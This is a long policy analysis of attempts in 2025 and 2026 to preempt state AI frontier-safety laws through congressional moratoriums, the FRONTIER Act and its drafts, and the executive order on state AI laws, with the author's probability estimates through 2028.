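Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a defender of the compromise, gave a different account, quoted in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*. He said Blackburn's withdrawal threw the Republican senators into confusion just before the final vote on the tax bill, and their leaders then arranged a unanimous vote to reunite them and avoid recording who had been on the losing side. He called the result "a really close win" for the ban's opponents. The floor proceedings fit his account. Cruz proposed adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no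 record of individual positions, and the votes were tallied only because Blackburn asked, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. Chilson and Cruz had reason to describe a defeat as narrow, but people on the winning side said much the same. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said the moratorium had looked as if it might survive only hours before the vote. Alvarez, who wanted it to fail, wrote that it failed because of flawed drafting and the contortions needed to meet the budget rules, and not because nearly every senator opposes a ban. (Advocates who want their supporters to stay alert also gain from calling a win narrow, so their agreement is worth a little less than it seems.)

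The vote count also suggests that the ban could have survived. It was already in the bill, so its opponents needed a majority to take it out. With all 47 Democrats in favor of removal, they needed four Republicans, because three would have made a 50–50 tie and an amendment fails on a tie. One reporter counted three likely Republican opponents that Monday night, after Blackburn had walked away from the deal. If that count was right, the ban's opponents were still one vote short, but Davis replied that there were more.

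Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has since sponsored a bill pairing preemption with federal rules, later called the moratorium a "messaging amendment", meant more to make a point than to become law. That is plausible for the House stage, when few people expected a flat ban to survive the Byrd Rule. IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress* reports that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee, admitted that leaders had not prepared their own members for it well enough. But the description does not fit what happened in June, when Cruz evidently meant to pass the provision. He rewrote it to satisfy the parliamentarian, won two rulings from her and then gave up half the ban's length to win over one senator.

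The second reading is therefore better supported. On June 29, 2025, a five-year ban with exceptions had roughly an even chance of becoming law. The tally shows that senators saw no advantage in defending a ban once it was lost, which is some evidence about its popularity, but the size of the tally should not affect the estimate.

### The defense bill

House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, this time with the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defense policy bill every year, so it attracts provisions that might not pass alone. Reports that Majority Leader Steve Scalise was considering the idea appeared on November 17, and Trump, who had stayed quiet in the summer, publicly backed it the next day. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) also describes pressure from outside Congress, by a coalition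 of technology companies with the support of the White House's AI chief.

The effort lasted about two weeks. On December 2 Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, although he was still looking for another. Democrats opposed it, as did several Republican members of Congress and governors. *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that campaigned against the ban, also cites a letter opposing the ban from more than 290 state lawmakers and others from faith leaders, whistleblowers and unions. When congressional leaders released the final defense bill without a ban, Trump turned to the executive order he signed on December 11.

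This attempt is harder to interpret than the first because, as Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reports, it was never clear what the ban's text would have been, and no chamber voted on it. Still, it shows that Trump's open support was not enough. A defense bill also needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so the ban's sponsors needed at least seven Democrats, whereas in June they had needed none. *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, an analysis by the AI news site Transformer, concluded that preemption without a meaningful federal substitute was "dead in the water". So far that has proved right. Over the following year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts to override state AI laws came from the executive branch, and none was a statute.

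### December 2026

Republicans keep their majorities until the new Congress meets in January, so they have a few weeks left to pass a ban. The obvious vehicle is again the defense bill, this time for fiscal year 2027. The House passed its version on July 22 by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* lists an AI incident-reporting program for the Defense Department among the bill's technology provisions, but no ban on state laws. A week earlier, the Senate failed to open debate on its own bill in a 50–46 vote that needed 60 votes to pass.

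The argument over AI in the final bill concerns exports of advanced chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, December 1, 2026) describes several competing drafts on chips and support for the idea from both parties' leaders in the House. It mentions no attempt to add a moratorium. The law firm Crowell & Moring also expects any AI action before January to concern chip exports (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

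The lack of a public proposal doesn't rule out a ban, since the 2025 push surfaced only three weeks before the final text. But Democrats could block a ban in the defense bill now, and they have no reason to agree to it weeks before they take over.

A reconciliation bill would avoid the 60-vote threshold, and the administration has asked for $350 billion in defense money by that route. But passing one with a ban attached in the time left would take near-unanimity among Republicans, who could not agree on a ban in 2025. The chance of a ban before the new Congress is therefore about half a percent, and at most 1%.

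### The range through 2028

In the new Congress Democrats will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Even if every Republican supported a ban, it would need more than 40 Democratic votes in the House and 16 in the Senate. Under reconciliation it would need only six Democratic senators, with the vice president breaking the tie. But both chambers must first adopt a budget resolution, and Democrats will decide what goes into it, so the route that Cruz used in 2025 is in practice closed until January 2029.

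Demand for a ban with no federal rules in its place has also weakened. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told a panel in December 2026 that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The industry wants one national standard. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, which makes such a ban harder for either party to defend.

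Congress could still ban state frontier laws without replacing them, as part of a deal on another subject. Suppose Democrats want a federal law on children's use of chatbots, and the president will sign it only with a clause that displaces all state AI laws. The law would replace state chatbot laws with federal rules, but it would act as a moratorium on SB 53 because it would not cover catastrophic risk. Negotiators could add the clause late to a long bill, and the 2025 compromise shows that they can satisfy the senators who care about children and musicians while leaving frontier laws unprotected. Most of the risk of such a ban in 2027 and 2028 comes from a trade of this kind. It would require many Democrats to overlook the frontier laws or give them up while several of their colleagues are writing frontier bills. A 0.5% to 3% chance of such a ban over the two years seems reasonable.

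Together with the weeks before January, that gives a range of 1% to 4% for a moratorium through 2028, and 2% is a fair single figure. This is much lower than the 2025 record alone might suggest, because a Congress under the other party's control differs from the one in which both tries failed. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough rule for scarce data, turns two failures in two tries into a one-in-four chance for the next, but it assumes that the next try resembles the last two.

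The range should go up if a must-pass bill includes a preemption clause that Democratic leaders support, but not just because a member of Congress introduces another stand-alone ban.

The five-year horizon used earlier runs past 2028, and the risk after that depends mostly on that year's election. If one party wins the presidency and both chambers and wants a ban, it could try reconciliation again, using the parliamentarian's 2025 rulings as a drafting guide. An estimate that runs to 2031 should assess the risk after 2028 separately and put it above 2%.

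## The chance and reach of a federal law that replaces state rules

A federal replacement law is a more likely threat to state frontier laws than a moratorium, but a less severe one. Four proposals for such a law appeared in 2026. Over the year, their preemption of state law narrowed from a single national standard for AI in general to a clause that would cancel only state rules weaker than the federal ones.

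Two other California laws help show how far each proposal reaches, because they regulate AI companies but have little to do with catastrophe. AB 2013 requires developers of any size to post summaries of their training data. SB 942 requires companies with more than a million monthly users to mark the images, audio and video their AI generates.

### The White House framework

Executive Order 14365 directed the president's staff to recommend a federal AI law, and the White House published its legislative framework on March 20. The framework calls for Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The order directed the staff to exempt state laws on child safety, data centers and a state's own use of AI. None of those exemptions would cover AB 2013, SB 942 or the three frontier laws.

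The framework is a set of recommendations without statutory text, so nobody can trace its effect clause by clause. It is also uncertain what Congress would offer in return for preemption. As of June, the White House was skeptical of any approach that imposes strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). A national standard with no duties on catastrophic risk would amount to a moratorium on SB 53.

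### The June draft

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican supporter of the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Members of Congress publish such drafts to collect comments before they introduce a bill. The draft combines preemption with detailed federal duties for frontier developers.

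The draft would have stopped states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Lori Trahan's office wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act, and "preempt" AB 2013 and part of SB 942. States could enforce none of these rules, but a federal duty would replace only the first three laws.

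That federal duty would sometimes be weaker than the state ones. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, compared the draft with the three state laws duty by duty. The requirements for published frameworks and transparency reports were nearly the same. Companies would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as in California, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The federal definition of an incident was wider in that it did not require anyone to have been harmed, and narrower in that it left out models that deceive their developers. The draft lacked the ownership filings that New York and Illinois require and the anonymous internal channel that California and Illinois give whistleblowers.

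The draft's audit requirements went well beyond those in Illinois. Every large developer would have had to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. These auditors would have judged whether the developer's safety practices were adequate, which Illinois does not require auditors to do.

AB 2013 would have been preempted with no binding replacement. Trahan's office defended this by arguing that the law burdens startups and open-source developers as much as the leading companies. A federal standards agency would have written voluntary standards to replace SB 942's watermark requirements. Generally applicable state laws, common-law claims such as product liability, and rules on how people use AI after its release would have remained.

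### What "specifically regulating" would mean in court

Everyone who analyzed the June draft expected it to preempt the three frontier laws. They disagreed about what else it would preempt, and Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, explains why. The draft's phrase "specifically regulating" appears in no existing preemption statute, so no precedent settles its meaning. It is narrower than "related to" in the Airline Deregulation Act, which covers any state law with a connection to the subject. It is probably broader than "expressly regulates" in CAN-SPAM, the federal law on commercial email, which covers a state law only if the law's text names the subject.

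In cases between those two, courts would have to choose whether to look only at what a state law's text regulates or at what the law makes companies do. Suppose a state requires companies that offer chatbots to ensure that the bots never encourage a child to self-harm. The text regulates a product after its release. But if a company can comply only by retraining the model, the law in effect regulates development, which the draft defined to include training, fine-tuning and the safety decisions made before release.

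Bullock expects judges to look at a state law's effects. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could no longer walk. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouse operations. California argued that it was regulating sales, but the Court said the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" and struck it down. The federal clause in that case was broader than the one in the June draft, as Bullock concedes, so the case supports Bullock's prediction but doesn't settle how courts would rule.

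On this reading, he thought the draft would almost certainly have preempted AB 2013, Texas's general AI statute, the weaker law that replaced Colorado's 2024 act, and some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions. He was unsure about the many state laws on children and chatbots, but the law firm DLA Piper told clients in *US Federal* that laws on companion bots would not be affected.

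The disagreement is over whether a company can comply without changing the model itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that it usually can't, claiming that retraining is the only way to stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide or a model from copying an artist's voice. That claim is overstated, since companies also screen a finished model's output and can refuse requests without changing its weights. ARI's argument about evidence is stronger. A worker who suspects that a hiring system discriminates may need records of how the developer trained it, and a state law requiring those records would look much like a rule on development.

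This dispute hardly affects estimates of SB 53's value, because the clause would preempt the act under either reading. It matters a great deal for state chatbot or discrimination laws, though, and it shaped the politics. Bullock thinks that child safety advocates and most of the AI safety community would have dropped their opposition if the clause had clearly covered only the frontier laws.

### The FRONTIER Act

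Obernolte and Trahan broke the draft into separate bills over the summer. They introduced the frontier safety part on July 23 as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. The bill drops "specifically regulating" altogether. Section 9(b) of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars states from adopting or enforcing any rule that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three subject areas:

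- disclosure of how a developer manages catastrophic risk, of its test results, and of model details that bear on such risk;
- audits and other outside checks of a developer's handling of catastrophic risk;
- reports to government about safety incidents.

Four savings clauses preserve generally applicable laws, rules on the use and deployment of AI (if they put no substantive duties on developers over training or release), laws protecting minors, and rules on the state's own purchases and use of AI. The preemption has no expiry date, unlike the June draft's.

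Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) states that the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act. The word "new" makes this less certain than the sponsors suggest. It could mean duties beyond those in the federal act, which would include all three laws, or duties that a state creates after the federal act passes, which would leave all three in force. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the bill, describes it as taking precedence over "new state laws". A court would probably follow the sponsors, because a ban on "enforcing" rules would have little effect unless it covered existing ones. But there is still perhaps a one-in-five chance that SB 53 survives the bill as written.

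If the bill preempts the three state laws, federal duties would match most of what they require and exceed some of it. Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework that meets minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department, which no state sets now. They would also undergo a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Developers that earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years would also have to hire a licensed organization to judge whether their precautions are adequate. Companies would have to report incidents within 72 hours, as in New York, including loss of control of a model even if nobody was hurt. The bill also requires ownership filings, which were absent in June. State attorneys general could sue to enforce the federal duties, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent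 catastrophic risk, a power that none of the three state laws creates.

AB 2013 and SB 942 would probably stand. AB 2013 requires disclosure about training, but Section 9 covers such disclosure only where it relates to catastrophic risk. A developer could still cite the condition about training duties in the savings clause on deployment and argue that Congress meant to keep states out of training altogether. That argument is weak because the condition limits what the savings clause protects and doesn't widen the ban.

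In several places, though, the federal rules do not closely match the state rules they would replace. Section 9 has no delayed start, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit begin a year after enactment. Commerce would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports, and assessments of the largest companies would start up to a year after Commerce licensed the first organization able to do them. For some months, then, neither the states nor the federal government would be enforcing rules on frameworks or incident reports.

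Section 9's ban on state incident-reporting rules also covers more companies than the federal reporting duty does. The ban applies to safety incidents involving any AI model, while the federal duty applies only to developers of models above 10^26 operations. A state could not require the maker of a smaller biology model to report safety incidents, and no federal rule would require it either. The bans on state disclosure and audit rules are narrower because they are limited to catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk from frontier models. They should therefore not affect state rules for smaller models.

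Under the FRONTIER Act, whistleblowers would depend on state law. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives them no way to report a violation. But the whistleblower protections in California and Illinois would most likely remain in force, because protection against retaliation is not disclosure, an audit or an incident report by the company.

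The bill would also shield licensed assessors from lawsuits under state or federal law over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, except in cases of willful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury. Although this provision is outside Section 9, it would also preempt state law, and it would remove a threat that might otherwise keep assessors honest.

Section 9(b) does not forbid a state from setting a safety standard, such as the original RAISE bill's ban on releasing dangerous models. Such a standard limits what a company may do, while the three subject areas cover what it must disclose, have checked or report. A company would surely sue, and a court might find that the state standard conflicts with the federal one. Still, a federal ceiling on state rules in only those three areas would leave states more room than the June draft did.

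### The floor version

H.R. 9925 went mainly to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and partly to the Science Committee. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing and a December floor vote on a package that combined the pieces of the June draft. The midterm elections changed the negotiations. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a rewritten bill that turns Section 9(b) into what she calls "floor preemption". Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that this would displace only less stringent state laws. The rewrite would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

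She has not released the text, and how much a floor helps the states will depend on two details. The first is whether judges would compare laws as a whole or provision by provision. SB 53's whistleblower rules are stronger than anything in H.R. 9925, but its deadline for incident reports is weaker than the federal one if that stays at 72 hours. A comparison by provision would replace the deadline and keep the rest. The second is whether state duties identical to the federal ones would survive. Broadband Breakfast reports that state laws "more protective" than the bill would survive, which leaves identical ones in doubt, whereas under Politico's description they would survive too. Losing them would matter little, because the same duties would apply under federal law.

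The table shows the likely result for each state provision. The last column is based on the assumption that the federal duties in H.R. 9925 carry over into the rewritten bill.

| State provision | June draft | H.R. 9925 as introduced | Floor version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks and transparency reports (all three states) | Fall; similar federal duties | Fall; similar federal duties, frameworks after a year | Stand where stricter |
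| Incident reports in 15 days (California) | Fall; same federal deadline | Fall; federal deadline of 72 hours | Yield to 72 hours |
| Incident reports in 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | Fall; federal deadline of 15 days | Fall; same federal deadline | Unclear, but little at stake |
| Annual audit (Illinois) | Falls; stronger federal audits | Falls; similar audit, plus assessments for the largest companies | Stands where stricter |
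| Ownership filings (New York, Illinois) | Fall; no federal duty | Probably fall; similar federal duty | Stand where stricter |
| Whistleblower protections (California, Illinois) | Unclear; weaker federal version | Probably stand; no federal version | Stand |
| Training-data summaries (AB 2013) | Fall; no federal duty | Probably stand | Stand |
| Watermarks (SB 942) | Fall in part; voluntary federal standards | Probably stand | Stand |

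### Who wants which version

Technology companies want one set of rules. Two of their trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft. A third, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its chief economist expects from faster AI adoption, so the total depends almost entirely on how much he thinks state laws slow adoption. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, and the frontier laws can account for very little of it because they apply to only a handful of companies.

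Keith reports a more concrete complaint from Matt Schruers, the association's head, that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. H.R. 9925 wouldn't resolve this conflict, because it leaves in place state laws that protect minors from AI. This may help explain why CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill.

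Its sponsors make a narrower argument that fits the frontier laws better. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, calls for uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". The three laws are now similar enough that this is mostly a prediction. A patchwork could still develop, because New York's new office can write its own rules and Democrats will hold 30 governorships from January, six more than before the election.

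State legislators have objected across party lines. More than 200 of them, from 42 states, signed a letter in June against the draft's preemption clause. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, told a panel in December that three years of preemption is "a lifetime in AI". Yet he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states, which is roughly how H.R. 9925 divides the work. (His own Utah bill would require safety protocols and incident reports from AI companies, so he seems unwilling to wait for Congress.)

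Unions and consumer groups, including the AFL-CIO, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge, opposed the June draft. On the same panel as Fiefia, Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, described the law the consumer side prefers. Congress would match the strongest state protections, include no clause barring state action, and leave judges to settle any direct conflicts under ordinary preemption doctrine.

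Bullock takes a middle position. He calls cancelling state rules on transparency, incident reports and audits in return for robust federal rules on the same matters a "very reasonable compromise". He judged the June draft harmful on balance because it would also have cancelled laws unrelated to catastrophe and blocked any the states might pass through 2029, when the risks may be greater and stronger laws easier to enact. H.R. 9925 comes close to the trade he described, and King quotes him calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". His objection about future laws still applies to it, since its ceiling never expires.

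In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Trahan said she would preempt state laws only in return for "the strongest possible federal standard". She said that preemption without a meaningful standard is a moratorium, which she would not support. Her own party doubted that the June draft met this condition. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Republican Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

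### The arithmetic of the next Congress

H.R. 9925 expires when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. A vote before then is very unlikely, because Trahan is rewriting the text and her party will have more power in a month.

In the new House, Democrats can pass a bill without any Republican votes. In the Senate they have 56 seats, so they need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate. Roy's remark suggests that some conservatives dislike preemption more than they dislike regulation, and the six sponsors of H.R. 9925 show that some Republicans will vote for binding duties on frontier companies.

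The president is the harder obstacle. Overriding his veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which means about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate even if every Democrat votes in favor. Republicans rarely defy a president of their own party in such numbers, so in practice any replacement statute before 2029 needs him to sign it or at least not veto it.

The president favors preemption, and his framework asks for a light federal standard. Democrats will control which bills reach a vote, and Trahan, the most active of them on this subject, now wants a federal minimum that states can exceed. A bill that satisfies her allies would therefore give the president little of what he asked for, while one that satisfies him would have to get past Democratic committee chairs. The most likely compromise is something like H.R. 9925, which would bar stricter state rules on a few subjects and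 impose real federal duties. Negotiators could also add an expiry date or exempt state laws already enacted.

His position may also have softened. Bullock describes a marked shift in the administration after April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and said it could find and exploit software flaws. Officials who had dismissed such risks began to discuss mandatory licensing, and in June the Commerce Department used export controls to force a related model off the market. The leading companies have since promised the White House that they will use outside auditors, so a law requiring audits would change less for them than it would have a year ago.

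Other evidence suggests delay. Incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, and investigations make up much of the Democrats' agenda for 2027. On the December panel, Butler did not expect a bill to become law within a year, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one in that time, and Schruers expected some movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive. Their pessimism should lower the estimate but not determine it, because none of them was speaking about a narrow frontier bill and the estimate covers two years rather than one.

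### Estimates through 2028

The figures below are judgments of the chance that both chambers pass each type of statute and, separately, the chance that it then becomes law. A bill counts as passed only if Congress sends a final version to the president, so a House vote alone does not count.

| Type of replacement statute | Both chambers pass it | Becomes law if passed | Chance through 2028 | Plausible range |
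|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad ceiling: bars state rules on AI development in general, with federal frontier duties (June draft) | 3% | 70% | 2% | 1–4% |
| Narrow ceiling: bars state rules only on matters that federal duties cover (H.R. 9925) | 13% | 75% | 10% | 5–18% |
| Floor: bars only weaker state rules (November outline) | 20% | 30% | 6% | 2–12% |

The floor is the most likely to pass Congress, because Democrats will write the first text, but the least likely to be signed. The 30% mostly covers cases where Congress attaches a floor to a large bill the president needs, or where an AI incident makes a veto too politically damaging. A narrow ceiling is less likely to pass, but most that pass would become law, because Democratic leaders would be unlikely to hold a vote without a White House deal. A broad ceiling would require Democrats to override state laws that their governors signed and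 their union allies defend.

There is about an 18% chance that one of the three types of replacement statute becomes law before 2029, and an 82% chance that none does. Only the two ceilings, at 12% combined, could remove a state duty stronger than the federal one. These figures don't include the 2% estimate for a moratorium.

The total depends most on the narrow ceiling. A probability of 20% for it would be reasonable if Obernolte and Trahan agree on a common text again, or if the White House endorses a bill with mandatory audits. The probability should drop to about 5% if Democratic leaders commit to a federal floor and the president threatens to veto it, unless the two sides are visibly bargaining. A hearing or a committee vote alone should change the estimate little. Eleven bills from the June draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

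## What executive pressure has done to state laws

While Congress argued over a federal law, President Trump tried to stop state AI laws with powers he already had. Executive Order 14365 gave federal officials seven instructions. A year later they had completed two, half finished two and apparently done nothing about the other three. Nobody has reported a state losing money under the order, but a one-sentence White House memo helped kill a frontier safety bill in Utah.

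A draft of Trump's AI executive order, leaked in November 2025, attacked SB 53 by name and called the idea of catastrophic risk a "purely speculative suspicion". The version Trump signed on December 11 (Federal Register, 2025) names only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, thought this edit made it "merely probable", rather than "virtually certain", that the administration would target SB 53.

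### What the order asked for and what followed

| Instruction | Due | Result by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9; merged into a broader task force in October |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11 | No sign of publication |
| Notice barring listed states from leftover BEAD money | March 11 | Partial notice in September, without the AI condition |
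| Conditions on other discretionary grants | None | None reported |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Clock not started |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on state laws and "truthful outputs" | March 11 | Proposed July 1, not final |
| Recommendation for a federal law | None | Framework published March 20 |

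The Justice Department was the only agency to meet a deadline. Its *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo from the attorney general, created a unit solely to challenge state AI laws. Bullock expected the unit to find few good targets, because any company that faced a costly state law in conflict with existing federal rules could already have sued, and he knew of no such suit against the best-known laws. The department did join a challenge to Colorado's AI Act, but the state replaced the act with a weaker law in May before any court ruled.

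In October the attorney general merged that unit into a new Super Intelligence Task Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of all kinds). The task force inherits the unit's open cases and staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* (2026), so the department can still sue a state. But its memo, as described in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), is mostly about foreign governments, criminal organizations and fraudsters who misuse AI. Challenging state laws is now a small part of the task force's assignment, which probably makes new suits a little less likely.

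The Commerce Department's list matters more than the lawsuits because much of the order depends on it. The list had to include at least the laws that force AI models to alter truthful outputs and those that may unconstitutionally compel companies to disclose information. An official hostile to SB 53 could try to put its publication requirements in the second group. On March 6, Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) predicted that the list would be out within a week and that the California and New York frontier laws were likely to be among the first targets.

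The Commerce Department has almost certainly never published its list of state laws. The list did not appear the week it was due, and Mondaq's *The Curious Case Of Executive Order 14365's Impact On AI Regulation* (2026), written after the deadline, found that almost none of the agencies' work had arrived. The list was still missing in late May, according to the National Law Review (2026). At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast named an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement as the year's main federal moves against state laws, and did not mention a list.

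That left the FCC with no start date and NTIA, the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, with no states to exclude. The delay may still have suited the White House, because a published list would have reassured every state not on it, while without one a cautious legislator has to guess whether their state would be listed.

### The frozen broadband money

States can spend BEAD money left over after construction, called "non-deployment funds", on related needs such as digital skills training. The Trump administration rewrote the program's rules in 2025 to make construction cheaper, which left about $21 billion of the $42.45 billion unspent. The order directed NTIA to bar states with listed AI laws from receiving this leftover money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

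NTIA has kept postponing the rules. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in April that they would come within about two months, and in June the agency's head, Arielle Roth, promised them for the summer (Broadband Breakfast 2026, *Roth*). On September 3 NTIA let states use some of the money for a new round of construction and left all other uses to later guidance, which will have to specify which states lose money over their AI laws (Broadband Breakfast 2026, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*). A day later, Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* that this guidance was not expected soon. Six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, were still asking for it at the end of the month (Keith 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

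So every state is waiting for its money, whatever its AI laws. Michigan has more than half a billion dollars on hold, according to Harvest Public Media's *Federal delays are holding up $21 billion for rural internet projects* (2026). New Hampshire has nearly $200 million on hold, more than ten times what it received for construction. As long as NTIA withholds the money from everyone, a state gains nothing by dropping an AI law. The delay also annoys Republicans whose states want the money, so cutting off some states permanently would cause the president political trouble in his own party.

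California and Illinois, two of the three states with frontier laws, were the last to win approval for their construction plans. Roth's stated objections concerned faulty maps in California and high costs in Illinois, and NTIA had approved both plans by late August, so the delays are weak evidence of retaliation. NTIA's treatment of net neutrality is a better guide to what it might do. It requires states whose laws make internet providers treat all traffic alike to exempt the providers that take BEAD money. The agency is evidently willing to use the program against a state law, at least one that regulates broadband companies.

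AI laws are further from the program's purpose. Congress set the formula for dividing the money and did not authorize NTIA to withhold it over unrelated policies. Bullock found it hard to take seriously the order's claim that scattered AI rules threaten broadband construction. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island threw out the Transportation Department's similar attempt to make its grants depend on help with immigration enforcement. The judge found that the department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's limits on conditions on federal spending.

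States would have a harder time challenging NTIA's decisions on BEAD. The BEAD statute exempts those decisions from the law under which courts usually strike down arbitrary agency action. In suits under the statute itself, a court can overturn a decision only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. Bullock thinks states could argue around these barriers and would have a decent chance of winning. Even so, a state that expects to wait years for a ruling may decide that an AI bill is not worth the trouble.

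The instruction on other grants reaches further. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, and agencies have some discretion over more than a quarter of it. Under the order, agencies are to consider requiring a state either not to enact a conflicting AI law or, if it already has one, to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasts. A state that signed would keep its law on the books but could not enforce it for several years, much as under a moratorium. Bullock expects most grants to be safe, because Congress did not design them with AI regulation in mind. In June, Levy found no indication that the White House had withheld money from any state over AI.

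### The FCC and the FTC

The FCC instruction bears most directly on the frontier laws, because it asks the agency to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state ones. If the FCC could adopt a weak standard, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be the obvious laws for it to preempt. But the Communications Act gives the agency power over telecommunications services, which do not include AI models. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who strongly supports preempting state AI laws, calling the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Recent Supreme Court decisions also make judges less willing to let an agency claim broad new powers under an old statute.

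The FTC got further, voting 2–0 on July 1 to propose a policy statement and take comments on it until July 31. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the agency would use that ban against companies that secretly steer an AI system toward ends its users did not ask for, such as an ideological agenda. The FTC (2026) argues that a state law forcing a company to distort outputs in this way would make the company deceive consumers, so the law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The agency gave Colorado's act as its example, and Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the proposal covers the replacement law too.

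Each step of this argument can be disputed. Bullock, writing before the proposal, pointed out that Colorado's original act banned only discrimination that was already unlawful, and that nothing in it seemed to require an untruthful answer. A company could also avoid deceiving anyone by disclosing how its system works. As far as he could tell, the FTC had never used the deception ban to override a state civil rights or consumer protection law. The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the agency that it cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) and the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia also filed a joint comment. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

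A final statement would not bind a court, but companies could cite it when a state tries to enforce a law, and some might adjust their products to avoid an FTC case. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) warns that companies risk enforcement even when they alter outputs to comply with a state law. This has little effect on the frontier laws. SB 53 requires companies to publish documents and report incidents, but it does not regulate a model's answers. The FTC's theory punishes concealment, so it is hard to use against a disclosure law. Spencer Fane says the agency does not object to companies blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks.

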